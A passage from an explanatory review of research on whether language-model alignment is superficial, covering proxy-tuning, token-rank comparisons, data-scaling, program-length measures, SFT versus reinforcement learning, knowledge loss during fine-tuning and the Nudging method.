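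A map of this kind can also restore lost safety training. After a round of fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b-chat gave answers with the worst harmfulness rating to 96 percent of AdvBench requests. Attaching the map cut this to 8 percent and lowered the model's MMLU score by one point. Adding the URIAL prompt instead left the share at 93 percent.

### Shallow does not mean small

Llama-2-7B's output layer has a row of 4,096 weights for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, or about 131 million numbers. The correction is the same size, so at 16 bits per number it takes up 262 megabytes, while URIAL's 671-word prompt takes up a few kilobytes. The transferable map is larger, since a full table from 32,000 logits to 32,000 logits has about a billion entries.

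"Superficial" in this study therefore means close to the network's output, not small. A change can be both deep and small. For example, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds trainable weights to layers throughout a network, often less than 1 percent of the total. If aligned models do better at maths because their deeper layers changed, the change in those layers could still be slight.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that output-layer training on a newer model, Olmo3-7B, was less compact and less accurate on GSM8K than other ways of adapting the model. They see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single linear layer can reach it. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it does not explain why the restyled model got the sum wrong in the bakery problem, when the text contained everything it needed.

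### Style levels off before reasoning does

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the prediction behind LIMA, that a small set of examples is enough, on tasks that have checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and more examples, up to 10,000 or the end of the data. In each case a power law fitted the score *P* closely:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

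*D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and task. Extra data helps less when *b* is larger. The last column below, calculated from *b*, gives the relative rise in Llama-3-8B's score when the data grows tenfold.

| Task and test | Training examples | *b* | Rise for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 7.66 | 35% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 2,700 | 7.77 | 34% |
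| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval), Conifer data | 5,000 | 11.90 | 21% |
| The same test, Dolly data | 15,000 | 21.12 | 12% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 23.43 | 10% |

For maths, the fitted curve gives a score of about 36 percent with 100 examples, 48 percent with 1,000 and 62 percent with all 7,500. Maths scores therefore did not level off within the available data, although the first 100 examples raised them far more than any later hundred. Results on a newer private test, GSM1k, followed a similar trend, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the improvement. Coding improved much less, which fits the hypothesis better. On every task, the better base model stayed ahead as the number of examples grew.

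To separate style from reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o check each wrong answer from the Llama 3 models for errors of format, reasoning and, in maths, arithmetic. The training examples broke each problem into smaller questions, answered them in turn and put the final answer after a marker. Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and hardly changed after that. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and then to its full size.

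Raghavendra and colleagues add that, for maths, the total number of errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ = 0.98) than with format errors ($r^2$ = 0.93). These values are weak evidence, because each is based on four training sizes and most wrong answers contain a reasoning error anyway. The different shapes of the curves are stronger evidence, because if training taught only a format, the score should have stopped rising when format errors levelled off.

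The content of the examples also mattered. The maths-tuned model scored three times as high as the LIMA-tuned one on GSM8K, though both were tuned on 1,000 examples. On multi-step questions, a model tuned on 1,000 of the task's own examples scored 36 percent, compared with 21 percent for one tuned on LIMA's. The researchers leave open whether their models improved at reasoning or learnt to apply the reasoning they already had. A model might well need thousands of examples before it uses an existing skill reliably.

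### Facts from after pre-training

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the claim that knowledge comes from pre-training. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ended, and wrote two questions about each. The first was directly about a fact, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the second required a further step, such as naming that artist's father.

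They compared the base model with a version tuned on older multi-step questions, which contained nothing about the events. They then gave both models information about the events, either by fine-tuning them on the direct questions and answers or by describing the event in the prompt.

| Percentage correct | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before receiving the news | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
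| After fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the tuned one. Accuracy on the direct questions rose too, but they are a poor test because the models had trained on them. The strict claim that all knowledge comes from pre-training is therefore false, though Zhou and colleagues wrote only that it comes "almost entirely" from there.

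Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. The fine-tuning results hardly support this, since the two models gained about the same amount and the tuned one started higher. The evidence is better when the event is in the prompt, because the tuned model gained 44 points on two-step questions and the base model gained 22.

Part of that difference is still stylistic. When the prompt included the event, the base model answered 34 percent of the two-step questions correctly. Tuning on LIMA's general examples raised this to 48 percent, and tuning on multi-step questions raised it to 71 percent. The additional 23 points could come from a skill in using new information, or from practising a format that suits the test, in which the model first recalls the event and then answers one small question at a time.

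### Measuring alignment in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle what "superficial" means by measuring $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that brings a model with weights $\theta$ to a score of $\delta$ on task *T*. Without the model, the shortest program has length $C(T_\delta)$, and the difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task:

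$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

The study estimates only the length of the shortest program that uses a model, because the shortest program without one is so hard to find. The researchers wrote the programs in Python and did not count standard software libraries toward their length. To shorten the programs, they used the model to compress the prompts and training examples. Words to which the model already assigns high probability take up very few bits, so examples that resemble its predictions add little to a program's length.

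Without adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and even the longest programs did not do much better. A program of about 500 bytes also improved Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Programs of about 500 bytes can hardly contain a method for solving maths problems or a knowledge of French.

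The researchers then compared two models before and after post-training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B scored at best 1.1 percent on GSM8K. The pre-trained model reached 67.6 percent with a program of about 625 kilobytes. On IFEval, the pre-trained model's best score was 68.5 percent, which required a program of about 3 megabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference, because the model was already close to its best.

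For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, post-training also raised the best score itself, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent on GSM8K and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent on IFEval.

Olmo3-7B can be cited as evidence that alignment is superficial, since pre-training took it from almost nothing to two thirds of the GSM8K problems and post-training mostly shortened the programs needed to reach high scores. But no program brought SmolLM3 above 58.4 percent on GSM8K before post-training, which can be cited as evidence that post-training adds competence. These results can't settle the question, because they give only upper bounds on program length. There may be a short program that brings the pre-trained SmolLM3 to 82.8 percent and that nobody has found.

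The upper bounds can also be very loose. The pre-trained SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, which is the size of a full new set of weights at 16 bits each. A program that stored the compressed training data and repeated the training should in principle produce the same weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K dataset at 30 million bits, less than a thousandth of the size of those weights. The 6.2-gigabyte figure is therefore not evidence that post-training has to add gigabytes of skill.

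The post-training of both models also included material based on GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained model's weights already contained part of what a program had to supply to the pre-trained one. The researchers acknowledge this and ran two further tasks to check.

They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that how much data a task needs depends on the target score, so a curve that keeps rising doesn't refute the hypothesis. Their definition allows for this by including $\delta$. But they decline to say how short the program must be, or how high the score, for alignment to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

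### Form from examples, function from reinforcement learning

Raghavendra and colleagues' study used only supervised training, so it can't show what reinforcement learning contributes. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, separated the two stages in a small base model, OLMo-2-1B. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, many of which they deliberately corrupted with wrong operations, invented numbers or missing steps. Then they trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average.

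Across 361 versions of the training data, corrupting the solutions greatly reduced accuracy after fine-tuning but had almost no effect on accuracy after reinforcement learning. With fine-tuning alone, accuracy fell from 43.6 percent with correct solutions to an average of 13.8 percent when every solution was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60 percent in both cases. A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning had almost no correlation with its accuracy afterward.

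The researchers then reduced the fine-tuning data to eight examples of three lines each. Each example posed a simple addition problem, and one version gave a wrong answer to every problem, such as 26 for 655 + 115.

| Training before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00 |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71 |
| Eight examples with correct sums | 60.93 |
| Eight examples with wrong sums | 69.30 |

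These scores are pass@2, the percentage of problems solved in at least one of two attempts. Eight wrong sums can't teach arithmetic, so they can only have taught the layout. Misra and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches form and reinforcement learning finds the function, meaning the reasoning that leads to right answers. Oddly, wrong sums did eight points better than correct ones, and chance differences between training runs may be large. But with larger sets of these short examples, both versions beat the full GSM8K solutions.

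The result counts against treating post-training as a single process. Fine-tuning behaved as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, while nearly all the lasting improvement came from reinforcement learning. The model trained by GRPO alone scored low partly because the marking accepted answers only in an exact layout. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 80.1 percent, so it could solve most of the problems, but not reliably. Fine-tuning before GRPO raised that figure by less than 10 points.

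### Does a better score mean a new skill?

Defenders of the style view can accept every score in these studies and still deny that post-training adds competence, because they hold that the base model already has the skill and post-training makes it easier to elicit.

One test of whether post-training adds competence is to let the base model try each problem many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly under greedy decoding but correctly after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, and a single attempt succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average. For these problems, training increased the frequency of correct answers that the base model could already produce. The study also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

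Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for the reply in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin every answer with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42 to 78 percent. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent, and that training had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The fixed opening made the base model's answers longer, but other openings that also lengthened answers scored below the base model with no fixed opening.

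Olmo-3-7B must have had the skill to solve competition problems before reinforcement learning, because two tokens can't contain a method for solving them. But its developers had put synthetic examples of worked reasoning into the last part of pre-training, and 83 percent of those examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model. When its answers had to begin with "Chicken", it solved 37.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the unedited data and given the same opening. The base model had already trained on the kind of reasoning examples that earlier developers kept for post-training, so its result is a poor guide to what a model trained only on ordinary web text can do.

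On harder problems, style seems to explain less of the gain from post-training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Starting each answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2 percent, about a third of that gain. A sampling method that favours whole answers with a high probability under the base model brought no consistent improvement, although it should have helped if training had only made already probable answers more probable.

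Zhang, Lu and colleagues then had the base model generate the answers but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. Accuracy rose to 18.4 percent. When they kept the same first word but used the base model's top token at such positions, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent. Most of the gain on these problems therefore depended on later tokens that the base model would not have produced by itself.

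## The view that tuning the weights loses some of what the base model knew

The third view of alignment starts from the fact that proxy-tuning doesn't show whether the 70B chat model kept everything its base model knew. In proxy-tuning, the base Llama-2-70B follows instructions with the help of a logit offset from a 7B pair, and most of its knowledge comes from its own 70 billion weights, which assistant training left unchanged. Its success shows that this knowledge is compatible with an assistant's behaviour, but Meta did change the weights to make the 70B chat model, and that could have removed some of the knowledge.

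### Whose weights supply the knowledge

An aligned model's logits always equal its base model's logits plus a difference, but this doesn't mean that the aligned model keeps everything the base model knew. Suppose the base model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, and tuning changes these to 0.02 and 0.98. The difference lowers Canberra's logit by about 6.1 relative to Sydney's. Adding it to the base logits gives exactly the tuned model's wrong prediction, because the difference includes the forgetting.

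Proxy-tuning takes its offset from a smaller pair of models, so whether a fact survives depends on what those models learned. If neither small model learned where a minor composer was born, tuning had nothing to erase, and the large model's answer will come through unchanged. If the small base model did learn the birthplace and tuning damaged that knowledge, the offset carries the damage into the large model's answer.

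Proxy-tuning therefore best protects the facts that only the large model has learned. Tuning the large model directly could erase those facts, and we can't tell from a proxy-tuned model's score whether it did.

### What a count of changed tokens would miss

Token ranks compare a base model with its own aligned version, so in principle they can reveal forgetting, but a small loss would be hard to distinguish from changes of style. For example, at Llama-2-7b-chat's rate of 7.8 percent, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would contain about 15,600 shifted positions. Suppose each answer states ten facts, and each fact depends on one token that the base model would also have chosen. Each time the aligned model forgets a fact and writes a token outside the base model's top three, it adds only one shifted position to that total.

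| Facts forgotten | Extra shifted tokens | Share of tokens shifted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7.800% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 7.805% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 7.85% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Forgetting one fact in a thousand raises the share of shifted tokens by 0.005 percentage points, and forgetting one in ten raises it by 0.5. The three model pairs that Lin and colleagues studied differed from one another by more than that.

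A real count could miss still more lost facts. If the aligned model gives a wrong name that the base model ranked second, the position counts as marginal rather than shifted. If the aligned model leaves the name out, there is no position at which to compare the two models. A list of the most common shifted words wouldn't help either, since each lost fact might involve a different word.

### More truthful answers from untouched weights

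In the proxy-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues, the proxy-tuned models answered TruthfulQA's open-ended questions more truthfully than the chat models at both sizes, which seems to show that tuning the weights loses some knowledge. Two classifiers built on GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative.

| Model | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
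| 13B base | 56.9 | 90.7 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 90.5 | 91.4 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 93.0 |
| 70B base | 60.0 | 93.6 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| 70B chat | 85.8 | 93.8 |

The lead at 70B is 6.5 points, or about 53 of the 817 questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that methods that leave the weights unchanged may preserve knowledge better, and they describe full fine-tuning as an invasive approach that risks forgetting. They did not test this suggestion separately.

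Some of the lead comes from caution. An answer that makes no claim can't be false, and the published scores imply that the classifiers counted such answers as truthful. For the proxy-tuned 70B model, 92.3 percent of answers were truthful and 85.1 percent were both truthful and informative, which leaves 7.2 percent that were truthful but uninformative. Its uninformative answers also totaled 7.2 percent, so all of them must have been counted as truthful. The same subtraction gives 6.2 percent for the 70B chat model. Uninformative answers therefore account for 1.0 point of the 6.5-point lead at 70B and 1.6 points of the 3.2-point lead at 13B.

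The remaining 5.5 points at 70B come from true and informative answers, but even these may not require more knowledge. Many TruthfulQA questions prompt the model to repeat a myth, and a model that habitually replies that there is no scientific evidence for a claim will do well on them. The 7B chat model gave true and informative answers 81.3 percent of the time, against 79.6 percent for the 70B chat model. Meta had tuned the weights of both, and the 7B model surely knows less. Part of the proxy-tuned model's advantage may therefore come from a sceptical habit introduced by the small pair's offset.

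Liu and colleagues also found that the system prompt they used for this test greatly improved the chat models' performance, so the scores reflect the models' default behaviour as well as their knowledge.

In the multiple-choice version, a model gets no credit for declining to answer. It had to pick a letter from a list that had the best answer and up to three false ones in random order. The chat models beat the proxy-tuned models by 4.2 points at 13B and 9.1 points at 70B. If direct tuning had erased much of the knowledge needed for TruthfulQA, the chat models should have done worse here too. But their lead doesn't prove that they know more, because the 7B pair also influences which letter the proxy-tuned model picks, and the 7B chat model got only 55.9 percent right by itself. Overall, TruthfulQA is poor evidence that the chat models forgot anything.

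### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

A more direct test is to vary how much of the network can change during training. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) trained the same base models on example answers using both full fine-tuning, which adjusted all or most of the weights, and LoRA, which trained only a small set of added weights. The base models were Llama 2 at three sizes, Mistral 7B and Phi-1.5, and the training sets ranged from 1,000 to 326,000 examples.

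Ghosh and colleagues measured base ranks, base probabilities and KL divergence for each tuned model. After LoRA, predictions stayed close to the base model's regardless of training set size, while full fine-tuning moved them much further. With LoRA, the divergence was concentrated in the first 5 percent of each sentence and then dropped sharply, whereas after full fine-tuning it was spread more evenly. The tokens that shifted after LoRA were mostly words like "However" and "typically", but full fine-tuning shifted words of every kind.

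GPT-4 Turbo then rated the answers to the 800 ordinary requests in just-eval-instruct. The table gives its factuality ratings, out of 5, for some of the models. Alpaca is a set of answers that an OpenAI model wrote, and Tulu is a mixture of public instruction sets.

| Base model | Training examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca, 52,000 | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | Tulu, 1,000 | 3.48 | 2.13 |
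| Llama-2-7B | Tulu, 326,000 | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| Llama-2-13B | Tulu, 326,000 | 4.05 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | Tulu, 326,000 | 4.43 | 3.75 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca, 52,000 | 4.29 | 1.20 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge. To find the source of the errors, four experts marked phrases in the answers that were false or didn't help with the request, then searched the training data for them. They traced 87 percent of 1,000 such phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about a related concept, compared with 13.9 percent of 500 phrases from models tuned with LoRA. When asked what causes the northern lights, one fully tuned model listed places to see them, because its training data included an answer about where to go.

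About 89 percent of the tokens in the phrases that also occurred in the training data were at shifted or marginal positions. The base-rank method can therefore detect damage when it is common, so the low share of shifted tokens in Llama-2-7b-chat is fair evidence that Meta's training did no damage this severe. Ghosh and colleagues note that the preference-trained models in the 2023 study behaved more like the LoRA models in their own study than like the fully tuned ones.

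The training recipe may explain part of the loss. Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, although full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for trivia and maths, they used 0.00002, larger batches and two passes through the data instead of three. The fully tuned Mistral model scored 1.20 for factuality and only 1.77 for clarity, which suggests general damage more than lost knowledge. With the Tulu data, the fully tuned Llama-2-7B became more factual as the training set grew from 1,000 to 326,000 examples. If further training simply erased more knowledge, the score should have fallen.

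Some of the errors also came from the length of the answers rather than from forgetting. Models tuned on LIMA's long example answers wrote long answers even on subjects they had little information about, and made up details to fill the space. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the example answers and trained again, the factuality rating for Llama-2-7B with LoRA rose from 2.94 to 3.16. A base model writing at the same length might have made up just as much.

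Tuning the weights does not always lose this much knowledge. Llama-2-7b-chat outscored all the 7B versions that Ghosh and colleagues trained, and they attribute this to either its preference training or better example answers. Their own experiments included no preference training or reinforcement learning. LoRA does not always prevent the loss either. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that models trained with LoRA on new facts began to forget others they had been completely sure about.

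### A name that a model could not write

A far narrower loss came to light because users noticed it. The M2 models from the Chinese company MiniMax could not write the name of Ma Jiaqi, a member of the boy band Teens in Times, although they could say which group he belonged to and when he made his debut. The company published its investigation as *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*

"Jiaqi" is a single token in the models' vocabulary. MiniMax first suspected that pre-training had split the name differently, so that the model had never learnt this token. Its researchers tested this by giving the base model and the post-trained model the same prompt, which contained two example questions and answers about members of other bands and then asked who leads Teens in Times. The base model completed the answer with Ma Jiaqi's name, but the post-trained model did not. The model could therefore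 produce the name before post-training, and worked examples, which often bring out a suppressed ability, did not restore it afterwards.

Fewer than five examples in the post-training data contained the token "Jiaqi". The input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, had hardly changed. But in the output layer, the token's row of weights had changed more than almost any other. In the base model, the most similar rows belonged mainly to other Chinese personal names. After post-training, many belonged to tool-call markers and meaningless fragments. This would explain how the model could understand the name in a question but fail to write it in an answer.

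MiniMax blames the uneven coverage of the vocabulary in the post-training data. The mathematics of next-token training makes that plausible. If the hidden state at some position is $h$, the loss $L$ changes with the output row $w_i$ of token *i* as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for the token, and $y_i$ is 1 if the token is the correct one and 0 otherwise. Each training step moves the row in the opposite direction to this gradient. For a token that is almost never correct, $y_i$ is almost always 0, so nearly every step pushes the row away from the current hidden state. Each push is tiny because $p_i$ is tiny, but there are a great many of them and almost nothing pushes back.

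MiniMax measured the cosine similarity between each token's output row before and after supervised fine-tuning, which is 1 if the row still points in the same direction. It was below 0.95 for 9,805 of the 200,064 tokens, or 4.9 percent, and for 29.7 percent of Japanese tokens. The model put Russian characters into 47 of 100 answers to a Japanese question about when people give children money at New Year. When told to repeat the Chinese word for "land tax" three times, it wrote a different word.

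The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with about 500 extra conversations, each asking the model to copy out a shuffled list of about 8,000 tokens, so that every token was the correct answer at least 20 times. The new model named Ma Jiaqi as the band's leader, mixed Russian into only one of the 100 Japanese answers, and had no output row with a similarity below 0.97. It passed 13 of 16 cases in a wider set of difficult ones, compared with 4 for the model trained without the extra data.

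Shuffled lists contain no facts about anyone, so the new model must have learned who leads the band elsewhere in its training. Together with the few-shot test, this suggests that tuning impaired the model's expression of the fact without erasing the fact itself. The distinction may not matter to a user who asks for the name and doesn't get it, but it matters for the third view. Saying that tuning loses knowledge is too strong when the model retains the singer's group and debut date, but tuning also changes more than style, since the missing name is content.

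This is a company's account of its own model, with few test cases, but the comparison with the base model makes the loss unusually clear. The constructed example above would hide this kind of loss, because a set of 1,000 general prompts in English might never call for the affected tokens. Proxy-tuning would keep the large base model's output row intact, but it would not necessarily preserve the ability to produce the name. If the small model had trained on the same data, its own row for "Jiaqi" might have drifted too, and the offset would then lower the large model's score for the name.

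### The reply that little useful information disappears

Researchers can collect a base model's answers and check whether the aligned model still gives them, instead of starting from the aligned model's errors. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) did this with Llama-2-7B and its chat version in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests from LIMA, such as one asking who was the greatest woman in history. For each question, they drew five answers from the base model, with a plain prompt and with URIAL, and compared them with the chat model's answer.

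GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully the chat answer covered the information in each base answer, and separately how helpful the base answer was. The researchers also measured the overlap between the sets of words in the two answers, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

On the open-ended requests, base answers with a lot of information that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained the same material as the chat answer. Lake and colleagues conclude that the aligned model doesn't lose much high-quality information.

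The chat model's answers to the same question were more alike than the base model's, which looks like a loss of variety. But they also averaged 412 words on the controversial questions, compared with 37 for the base model with a plain prompt. The base model usually answered yes or no, and its answer could change between attempts, while the chat model more often presented both sides in one answer. The paper's title refers to this change from a range of views spread across many answers ("distributional pluralism") to a range of views within one ("Overton pluralism").

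GPT-4's factuality ratings also show no sign of a general loss. On the open-ended requests, the chat model scored 4.62 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the base model with a plain prompt and 4.56 with URIAL. On the controversial questions, the chat model scored 4.26, compared with 2.30 for the base model with a plain prompt and 3.64 with URIAL.

The measures are too coarse to rule out smaller losses. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each base answer as a whole, so a rambling answer could contain one useful fact that the chat model had lost and still count as unhelpful. Word overlap depends heavily on length. If a base answer has 40 different words and a chat answer has those plus 360 others, the overlap is only 0.1 even though nothing is missing. Five attempts at a question will also seldom bring out a base model's rarest knowledge.

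The researchers also tried to make the base model imitate the chat model using only prompts. With the best prompts, its closest answers were nearly as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's answers were to each other. Those prompts included a summary of the answer it was supposed to reproduce, so the experiment shows that the base model could write such an answer, but not that it would have found the content on its own. This part of the study tests whether alignment added something, so it can't tell us whether alignment also removed anything.

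Lake and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two sets of English questions and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Within those limits, they make a good case that ordinary, useful content survives alignment. Their result is compatible with the MiniMax case, because questions about opinions and advice would rarely depend on a rare name.

### A comparison that would separate the views

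Researchers could test whether tuning the large model's weights loses knowledge by giving the base, proxy-tuned and directly tuned models the same factual questions in the same answer format. They would need to compare the results question by question, because a model can lose some facts and gain as many others without changing its average score.

If direct tuning damages knowledge held in the large model's weights, the directly tuned model should miss facts that both the base model and the proxy-tuned model get right. If both tuned versions miss the same facts, the small pair's offset probably causes the same loss, so leaving the large weights unchanged doesn't prevent it. If neither version misses more of the base model's correct answers than the base model would miss by chance when retested, both have kept that knowledge.

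Holding the format fixed is difficult. Base models answer most reliably after a few worked examples, but Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 chat models struggle with such prompts and usually try to answer all the example questions too. Comparing the probabilities of possible answers is also a problem, because several correct wordings may split the probability. Multiple choice, with the model writing the letter of its answer, seems workable. On TruthfulQA, each chat or proxy-tuned model gave at most one answer out of 817 without a readable choice.

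The closest existing result is the TriviaQA experiment by Liu and colleagues. The directly tuned models scored slightly higher than the proxy-tuned ones, so leaving the large model's weights unchanged brought no advantage. But training on trivia gives a model practice in recalling trivia, which general assistant training may not. The untuned model's score doesn't show how much it knew, because the model had never learnt the answer format required for marking.

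A better test would use chat models and would need to be large or include many rare names. TriviaQA's evaluation set has 11,313 questions, so even if the base model knew every answer, forgetting one fact in a thousand would change only about 11 answers.

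## Whether few changed tokens mean a small change

Few changed tokens need not mean a small change, even though the small share of shifted tokens is the main evidence that alignment changes only style. That share was about 8 percent for Llama-2-7b and its chat version, and lower in some later studies. In these comparisons, the base model predicts each token after reading text that the aligned model has already written, so it only has to continue a good answer. That is much easier than starting one and keeping it good.

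A single token can decide a whole answer. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar, and the base model would begin with "Yes", while the aligned model begins with "No" and explains the danger in 200 tokens. Once "No" is in the context, the base model's top choice may match every later token. Counting shifted tokens by base rank then gives one in about 200, or 0.5 percent, although the two models would have given opposite advice.

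### How small differences compound

Take an aligned model's answer of 300 tokens, with 6 percent of them shifted. Suppose the base model gives the aligned model's token a probability of 0.1 at each of those 18 positions. Even if the base model were certain to match the other 282 tokens, the probability that it would make all 18 choices when sampling its own answer is

$$0.1^{18} = 10^{-18}$$

This holds even if the choices aren't independent, because each probability of 0.1 is already conditional on the earlier text. An aligned model that gave each of the 18 tokens a probability of 0.9 would make the same choices about 15 percent of the time.

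The figure of $10^{-18}$ exaggerates how much worse the base model's answers would be, because it is the chance of reproducing 18 specific choices. A user doesn't need those exact choices, and an answer that opened with "Sure" instead of "Great" might be just as good. To estimate the chance of a good answer, researchers have to grade complete answers written by the base model.

The same arithmetic applies to whole distributions. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the answers that model *P* writes gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Sparse but Critical* proves in an appendix:

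$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before position *t*. In the 300-token example, suppose one other token takes the remaining probability at each shifted position. The divergence at each of these 18 positions is about 1.76, for a total of 31.6. If the divergence at each of the other 282 positions is 0.002, they add less than 0.6. The divergence for the whole answer is therefore about 32, although the average per token is only 0.11. A typical answer from the aligned model is about $10^{14}$ times as likely under that model as under its base.

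The average in the chain rule runs over text that *P* writes, so when *P* is the aligned model, comparing the two models on its text is the correct way to measure this divergence. But the share of changed positions is not the size of that divergence. The comparison also doesn't cover cases where the aligned model continues text written by the base model.

### A small model that supplies one word in ten

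If a base model goes wrong at only a few positions, replacing the words there should be enough to make it behave like an assistant. *Nudging* tests this without using the large aligned model, and uses the base model's uncertainty to find the positions. When Llama-2-70b and its chat version processed the same maths answers, they disagreed more than 90 percent of the time at positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 included over 80 percent of the shifted positions but only 11 percent of all positions.

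During generation, a small aligned model supplies one word whenever the probability of the base model's top token falls below a threshold. Each time, the small model also drafts a short continuation. If the draft reaches the end of the answer, the method keeps it and stops.

In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 of them get called back. Asked how many weren't called back, the base model Llama-2-70b answered 21 without showing any working. With help from Llama-2-13b-chat, the answer began "Sure, I'd", and inserting "So, let's" later on led to step-by-step working. The base model then reached the right answer, 17.

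In most tests, the small model supplied about 10 percent of the tokens. With Gemma-2-27b it supplied only 5 percent, and the combination reached 93 percent of the large aligned model's performance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some individual tests. In the last-letters task, a model has to join the final letters of several words, and in the coin task it has to work out which way up a coin lies after some people flip it and others don't.

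| Family and test | Large base | Small aligned | Combination | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 10.0 | 25.5 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-2, coin | 47.7 | 45.0 | 57.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-2, GSM8K | 6.7 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2, last letters | 6.7 | 4.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| OLMo, GSM8K | 18.8 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 14.1 |

The last-letters result is the most persuasive. The small Gemma-2 model failed more than 95 percent of the time, so its few inserted words can't have supplied the skill. The large base model must have been able to do the task already, and the insertions made it work through the letters. The coin result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score about 50 percent. The large aligned models scored lower than that because they tended to reply that the coin had an even chance of landing either way.

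On GSM8K, the combination nearly matches the large aligned model for Llama-2, but for the newer Gemma-2 family it closes only half the gap between the small and large aligned models. *Nudging* leaves open how well the method works for models post-trained specifically for maths or code.

The small model can come from a different family than the base model. Pairing Gemma-2-27b with three different small models gives a useful comparison between knowledge and maths.

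| Helper | GSM8K, helper alone | GSM8K, with Gemma-2-27b | MMLU, helper alone | MMLU, with Gemma-2-27b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b-instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

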